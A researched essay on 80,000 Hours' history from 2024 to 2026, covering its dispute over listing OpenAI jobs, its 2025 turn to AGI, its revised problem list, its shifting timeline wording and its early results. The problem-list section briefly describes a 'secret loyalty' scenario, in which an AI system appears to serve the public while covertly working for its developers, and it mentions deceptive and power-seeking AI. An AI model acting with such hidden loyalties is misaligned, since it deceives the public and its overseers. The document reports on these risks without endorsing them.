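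The argument resumed in July, when Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), said in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. It had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control far more capable AI, delivered far less, and disbanded the team when its leader left. It had also used secret agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. Arnold accepted that some people might do good there, but said they would need unusual skill and inside knowledge, which a job board doesn't select for.

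Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied the same day that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Since the previous month's news, the board had listed only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. He didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the organisation. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models, so people protecting them would be doing good work.

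That argument is strong because it does not depend on trusting OpenAI. Arnold only weakly disagreed with it and dropped the point. The safety roles are harder to defend because their value depends on what the company means by "safety". Arnold estimated a 60% chance that one advertised alignment research job was really capabilities work. He asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI were using the word "alignment" for jobs that did nothing for safety.

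Barnes answered that the board already left out some OpenAI roles because staff weren't confident they were about safety. He now judged roles by team, and he did not expect the teams' descriptions of themselves to be "straightforward lies". He said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or made its stated goal less focused on safety. He also said he would reconsider the alignment team if its published research didn't match its description.

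These are real commitments that outsiders can check. But they would be slow to work, and they do not directly test whether a team gets the resources it needs, which OpenAI had promised and failed to provide. A team could keep its stated goal and publish papers while the company gave it too little computing power. Barnes accepted that the teams might have limited resources but still thought it was good for talented people to join them.

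Others in Arnold's thread asked what listing a job achieved, regardless of the job's merits. One commenter, Elizabeth, doubted that anyone capable of useful safety work at OpenAI would need 80,000 Hours to find the openings. She thought a listing might instead sway people on the fence, who would take it as a sign that the job was a good one. Jeff Kaufman, who had been defending the job board's general approach, conceded that he wasn't convinced seeing OpenAI's safety roles there would improve anyone's plans. This doubt about the benefit of listings is the best argument for delisting the safety roles, since it holds even if Barnes was right about the work. The argument is much weaker for security roles, because security specialists might never have thought of applying to an AI company.

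Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that disclaimers could not fully stop users from reading job listings as endorsements, because the site's whole brand was about careers that do good. The top of the board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. He suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind. He said he would lean towards the existing approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users read a listing as an endorsement, but nobody in the discussion produced such a survey. Another commenter, Habryka, liked the idea of different sections but wanted much blunter warnings. He drafted one that compared working at OpenAI to working at a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the company's harm.

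Barnes kept OpenAI on the board and changed the notice on its listings twice. The original notice mentioned only that OpenAI was the subject of "news stories relating to their safety work", and Barnes admitted he had neglected to update it. On 5 July he replaced it with a statement that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI and did not necessarily recommend others. By 8 August he had changed "recommend" to "post", reworded the link to the career review to mention "concerns about doing harm" instead of "considerations", and added a line about concerns over OpenAI's HR practices. He also changed "considerations" to "concerns" for Anthropic and DeepMind. Arnold called the August version an improvement.

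The career review changed more, though the dispute didn't prompt the rewrite. 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that staff had decided on the rewrite in May because the past year's events had made them more worried about these jobs. They replaced the line about companies being "reasonably inclined towards safety" with an account of OpenAI's failed attempt to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its broken promise on computing power. They now thought the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. Hilton had warned readers off marketing, fundraising and some technical work unless they felt "awesome" about the company. The new version extended this warning to sales, design, HR, operations and any research aimed at more powerful models. It also suggested alternatives, such as government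 AI safety institutes and nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities.

Both versions linked to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies could do to reduce risks, and noted that he had co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The new version also disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

80,000 Hours and Koehler also rejected the common excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so whoever accepts will probably do the harmful work better than the runner-up would have. Fast hiring and high salaries also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra applicant means more work gets done.

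80,000 Hours was wary of people taking a capabilities job for the experience and planning to move into safety later, but didn't rule it out. It quoted an anonymous adviser who thought the harm would be tiny, because about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021 and one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had already attacked the idea on the site's podcast, and a reader posted his remarks under the new article. He was happy for people to do real safety work at a company they had checked for themselves. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shared his view of the danger to help build the technology to gain career capital, when plenty of other employers offer experience with AI.

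Mowshowitz estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly pushing the frontier forward. If the number is a few hundred, one more person adds a share ten or more times larger than the conference figure implies, and the adviser's estimate of the harm is too low by about the same factor. The site did not adopt Mowshowitz's rule. In a copy stored in September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* still gave its recommendation as "it's complicated".

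## The turn to AGI and the rewording of the site, 2025 to 2026

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. Niel Bowerman, its chief executive since January 2024, posted the news on the effective altruism movement's forum, and staff put a version on the site in April. AI had topped the problem list since 2016, but staff had changed their view of how much time was left.

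80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gave three reasons for the shift. They said that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most staff would have guessed five years earlier. They also said that people could still influence the laws and norms around AGI, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to send more people into that work while the chance lasted.

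Staff's four goals for 2025 were to form deeper views on the biggest risks and how to reduce them, explain to people why and how to help, connect people with jobs, and build a faster organisation that automated more of its work.

To make room for work on AGI, staff would write almost no new articles on unrelated topics, do little or no research on careers in other causes, and spend less effort on building the effective altruism community. Old articles and podcast episodes would stay online, though less prominently. Staff would still go ahead with a commercial edition of the career guide, since the text was nearly ready and they had a book deal. They would judge new topics by how much the work would help AI go better, so pandemics and nuclear war could still qualify.

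Staff described the shift both as not "that big a change" and as one that should cause "real change". Bowerman's follow-up comment of 4 April, which set out tentative plans for each programme, suggests that the answer depends on the programme:

| Programme | Before | Plan from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All the site's problems | New articles only on topics relevant to AI safety; new readers still start with the career guide |
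| Podcast | About 40% of main-feed content on AI over two years | About 80% of episodes on AI |
| One-on-one advice | Priority for people interested in the top problems, especially AI | Much the same, with a higher bar for people mainly interested in other problems |
| Job board | Jobs across many causes | Slightly higher bar and more automation for jobs outside AI |
| Headhunting | AI | No change |
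| Video | New programme | Mostly AGI |

Several staff answered critics by saying that the organisation had been heading this way for years. That is true of advising and headhunting, much less true of the podcast, and least true of the articles. Luisa Rodriguez, a team member, counted only about 12 podcast episodes on AI out of 38 in 2024.

### The reception on the forum

The most upvoted comment came from a reader called Rockwell, who thought the new direction was valuable but wanted it to have a new name and its own organisation. Rockwell argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace an advice service that covered many causes and had 13 years of refinement and a trusted brand.

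80,000 Hours was a main entry point to the movement. It later reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. The survey only reached people who did get involved, and it doesn't show how many would have found another way in. But it predates the shift, so it is a reasonable measure of what the critics feared losing.

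Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, said he had found the movement while looking for ways to do good with his career, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI. Years later, AI received the biggest share of his donations. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, expected his group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice, because the group had presented the service as good for all kinds of careers.

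Arden Koehler, who led the web team, accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped to reach new people, such as older readers who might be more motivated by urgency. Koehler also argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience working on the right problem could still do more good. Barbe's story complicates this argument because he came to AI through general advice. How much it does so depends largely on how common such stories are, and nobody in the thread had figures.

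Staff had considered a separate AI website (Koehler suggested the name "10,000 Hours?") but leaned towards changing the existing one. Cody Fenwick, another staff member, said the current site did not reflect the urgency staff felt, and that they wanted to be honest about that urgency wherever they published. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that openness was better than "the mere appearance of openness" to every cause.

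The disagreement about breadth was over whether other people could provide general careers advice or AI careers advice faster. Jakob Lohmar argued that the movement needed one organisation giving advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. A commenter called Jason used the same reasoning to support the AI focus, arguing that the movement also needed a strong AI careers service immediately and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could provide one. Probably Good, a smaller careers nonprofit that had just restarted its advising, was a candidate to provide the general advice. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted broad career resources to exist but said his organisation lacked the staff to create them.

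Others objected to how 80,000 Hours had decided. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, thought it odd that the beliefs of one organisation's staff should settle a decision likely to change the whole movement, though he didn't suggest a vote. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, was reassured that it had been talking about the change for more than a year. Fenwick said one purpose of the post was to let other groups adjust. This exchange came after the decision, so it wasn't consultation, but critics did get a fuller account of the plans and an apology from Bowerman for not doing more to soften the blow.

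The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized 80,000 Hours from the opposite side. He saw no credible way for the transition to AGI to go well, and thought 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop AGI instead of supplying AI companies with ethical "window-dressing". Koehler replied that work on how a pause could function fell within the new strategy. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop.

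### Two sentences of purpose

In December 2016, 80,000 Hours listed global poverty, factory farming and existential risks in one sentence about its purpose. Its later statements have two parts, a general mission and a current priority. An undated statement from before the shift, which survives as a repost on the Chinese audio site Ximalaya, already had these two parts.

| Statement | Whom it helps into work on pressing problems | Current priority |
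|---|---|---|
| Undated, before 2025 | Students and recent graduates | Problems that threaten extinction or could make the long-run future worse |
| September 2025 review | Talented people | "Safely navigating the transition to a world with powerful AGI" |
| About page, stored May 2026 | Talented people | "Positively shaping the trajectory of AI" |

The general sentence has barely changed, except that it is no longer limited to young people. The second sentence used to cover a whole class of dangers and now covers one technology. On the About page, 80,000 Hours says that "most of our focus" now goes to AI, and that this choice follows more than ten years of research on over a dozen problem areas.

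In its May 2026 strategy statement, 80,000 Hours calls itself "cause-neutral", meaning that it would change its activities if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. The organisation is fairly open about its focus on AI, which the About page gives in the sentence after the general mission, but a reader who sees only the mission could still expect a broad careers service.

Staff also changed how they described effective altruism. On the forum, 80,000 Hours (2025) asked "Are EA values still important?" and answered "Yes!" In the version for its own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it asked instead whether the shift represented a change in values, and answered no. It also replaced "EA values" with "our core values", which it said the principles of effective altruism had "deeply informed". The values are much the same in both versions.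 The site has a far wider audience than the forum, and most of its readers would not have known the abbreviation.

### A new problem list and a new argument

In June 2025 staff revised the problem list to match the strategy. The old AI profile had mainly concerned power-seeking AI, so 80,000 Hours added "AI-enabled power grabs", in which a small group of people uses AI to seize control, near the top. They could do this through a "secret loyalty", where developers train a system that appears to serve the public but works for them, and it spreads through government and the army before anyone notices. Staff thought this problem might deserve extra people even more than AI takeover did, because so few worked on it, but they also thought it might be less pressing than it looked.

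80,000 Hours removed the "meta" problems from its list: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making, and global priorities research. Staff explained that ways of solving problems had always been hard to rank against the problems themselves. That is a fair point, and the articles stayed online, but two of the three areas that 80,000 Hours had fully recommended in 2016 were meta problems. Staff also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, since nuclear war is a major part of why such a conflict is so dangerous.

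The list still included problems other than AI. The site menu stored in June 2026 showed seven core problems, in this order: power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Below them were six "emerging priorities", including the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more decisions.

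The site's layout gives AI more weight than the list does. Staff redesigned the homepage in early 2025 and then built a separate AI section. The homepage saved in August 2026, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, still presents the organisation as a guide to fulfilling careers with a big positive impact. Further down, staff tell readers who want such a career to "urgently consider" working on AI, and they offer personal advice to people interested in helping advanced AI go well. They also write that AI risk "may be" the world's most pressing problem, while the May strategy statement puts it ahead of other problems "by a considerable margin".

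By 2025 power-seeking AI had its own profile, which staff updated that year with recent evidence. They also wrote profiles on power grabs, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment. That left the site without one argument for treating all these dangers as a group, which staff supplied in February 2026 with 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. The argument has five steps:

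1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields.
2. Until now, progress has depended on how fast people could produce and apply ideas. Replacing their labour could therefore transform society as the Industrial Revolution did.
3. The change could be extremely fast, because companies can copy AI workers and because AI could speed up AI research, giving better systems that speed it up further.
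4. A fast transformation would create many serious problems at once, some of them existential.
5. People can make progress on these problems, and few are trying.

Unlike the 2022 profile, which started with a system that has the wrong goals, this argument starts with the economy. It therefore covers people who misuse AI systems that follow instructions, as well as systems that don't follow them. Garfinkel's doubt about which goals training produces now applies to only one of the dangers. But the argument relies on a growth forecast with very uncertain inputs. For example, staff wrote that it might be feasible to run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer at once. They added that bioweapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI could justify concern even if AI doesn't transform the economy in this way.

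The fifth step has become harder to defend in one respect. Staff estimated that a few thousand people worked on the most important challenges from AI, compared with about 300 in a narrower 2022 count. On the 2017 scale, a tenfold increase in people lowers a problem's neglectedness score by two points. Part of the increase comes from counting a wider set of problems. Greater danger or better opportunities to help must make up for the rest, and staff claim both.

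### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

In the copy of the strategy page stored in December 2025, staff called it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI "by 2030". By the August 2026 copy, they had changed this to "within the next decade". Staff explain in a footnote that they used the old wording "through January 2026". They write that they still think AGI by 2030 is plausible, but now consider it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and give neither period more than a 50% chance.

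Someone could agree with the footnote while giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 15% chance in the five years after, or 40% and 45%. The chance of AGI by 2035 would be 25% in the first case and 85% in the second. Staff have therefore not said whether they think AGI by 2035 is more likely than not.

80,000 Hours made its one firmer statement in its May 2026 strategy, writing that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive work would "likely" exist by 2040 and might come much sooner. In a footnote, it explained that staff had chosen a conservative date so that the document would age well, and asked readers not to take it as their current view. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, the site's AI section as stored in November 2026, says trends suggest that companies "might succeed within the next decade".

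The dates are also based on different definitions of AGI. Bowerman told forum readers that staff mainly used Google DeepMind's definition, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the AI section, AGI has to outperform humans at most tasks, which is harder and should take longer.

The evidence for 2030 had been contested from the start. The forum post cited an aggregate forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. David Mathers objected that a system could meet that question's criteria by passing some tests and assembling a model car, without being able to do a job that lasts for weeks. Bowerman agreed that it was "a mediocre proxy" and said he had included it to show how far expectations had moved. Fenwick put the movement at more than 25 years, from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later, which is striking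 if the question stayed the same.

The new wording makes the forecast harder to test, a drawback not mentioned in the footnote. Anyone can check in 2031 whether AGI arrived by 2030, but "within the next decade" has no fixed end date on a page that staff keep editing.

Critics had asked what would count as failure. Håkon Harnes worried about the organisation's credibility if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. Koehler accepted the risk, and said slow progress would probably be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world. A commenter called untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a set sum or models missed a set benchmark by 2030. Another commenter asked whether staff would publish the warning signs they had promised to identify, and how likely they thought it was that the shift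 was a mistake. Staff did not reply to either commenter in the thread. Under the May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours would change course if it no longer believed AI was the top problem, but the strategy sets no threshold or date.

Such a commitment would have had little downside. It would have come into force only if staff were wrong about AI, and it would then have protected them from the temptation to wait another year.

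### Todd's book and his three scenarios

Todd's rewritten career guide came out in the United States on 26 May 2026 as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. It is still a general careers book, but revised "for the age of AI". The homepage promotes it with the old argument against following your passion and a newer argument that many supposedly safe careers are among the most exposed to automation.

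In his interviews about the book, Todd was more specific about timing than the site was. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he described three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within one to four years, and the feedback compresses perhaps five years of progress into three months to a year. In the second, automation comes in the early 2030s and further progress depends on building many more chips, so very powerful systems arrive by the end of that decade. In the third, current methods stall or become too expensive, and a long plateau follows. He called the plateau "increasingly unlikely" and said he would not mainly bet on it, though he thought a shortage of computing power could cause one.

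That month Todd said on 80,000 Hours' own podcast that he had been "pretty shocked" in February, when forecasters with some of the best records were telling him there might be a 10% chance of automated AI research that year (Qureshi, 2026). He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. The co-founder was passing on shorter forecasts a few months after staff had reworded the site to suggest a longer timeline. The two can be reconciled, because automating AI research is an earlier step than AGI, but they would give a casual reader quite different impressions.

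Todd advised people to plan around the years when they could have the most impact, rather than around the date of AGI, and thought everyone should look at least five or ten years ahead. He argued that training is still worthwhile over five years, because someone who spends one year becoming 20% more productive recovers the time in about four or five. That is slightly too generous, since one year of training followed by four years at 120% gives 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with five for someone who started immediately. To come out ahead over five years, training has to raise productivity by more than 25%. Todd said people can often do better than 20%, which seems reasonable for someone moving into a new field.

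He also told the podcast that there was plenty of work for people without technical backgrounds. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed were short of people for operations and communications, and he saw a large need for people in government. Ten years earlier, the site's first AI profile had presented research as the main way to help.

### What the job board lists now

Barnes said in March 2025 that the job board would raise its bar for listing jobs mostly in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Staff would rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which researches charities, and spend the time they saved on AI. They expected to miss more jobs at less established organisations. Barnes still counted biosecurity, nuclear security and building the effective altruism movement as relevant to a world with AGI.

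By September staff had tagged some AI jobs as highlights and were testing a way to sort jobs by relevance as well as date. They had also rebuilt the page of recommended organisations. It had shown the top employers for each problem, but now focused on employers with promising AGI work and some in biosecurity.

The notice about AI companies has become much blunter since the 2024 dispute over OpenAI. In a copy saved in March 2026, 80,000 Hours warned that the leading companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, which it called "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety job at one of these companies only if they could argue confidently for its impact compared with their other options, and had tested that argument on other people.

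The board still listed many such jobs in August 2026, including 39 at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all labeled "AI safety, policy & security roles only". In its March notice, 80,000 Hours had expressed confidence only in Anthropic's safety and security jobs and did not mention policy. Policy jobs are the hardest of the three to judge from outside, since a company's policy staff may argue for stricter rules or lobby against them.

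### Early results

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours published its first review since the shift. Staff had nearly skipped it, and they warned that its brevity made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be". They reported more energy and excitement inside the organisation. People had already spent more than twice as many hours on its content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. A 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views.

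Most of this growth probably owes more to video than to the strategy. Staff decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme and moved the podcast to video late that year. The podcast broke its monthly record for engagement in March 2025, the month of the announcement, before the new plans could have had much effect. More views also don't necessarily mean more career changes, and staff suspected that the YouTube audience was less engaged.

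The headhunting results are more informative because they concern jobs. In 2025, up to the review, staff knew of 15 cases in which their search led someone to take a role that otherwise probably wouldn't have been filled. A language model now drafted the candidate lists, which cut staff time per search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. The team delivered 100 searches in the second quarter, compared with a previous record of 47. It did not yet know how the automated lists compared with the old ones.

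The job board had 40 known placements so far in 2025, compared with 142 for all of 2024. This isn't good evidence of a fall, because people often report a new job late. The review also didn't try to measure how many people who would have come for another cause went elsewhere instead, a loss that critics had predicted.

The newer figures are running totals. By early 2026 over 3,000 people had told 80,000 Hours that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it, and by November it said it had helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk. Staff don't break down either total by year, so the totals don't show whether people have been moving into AI work any faster since March 2025.
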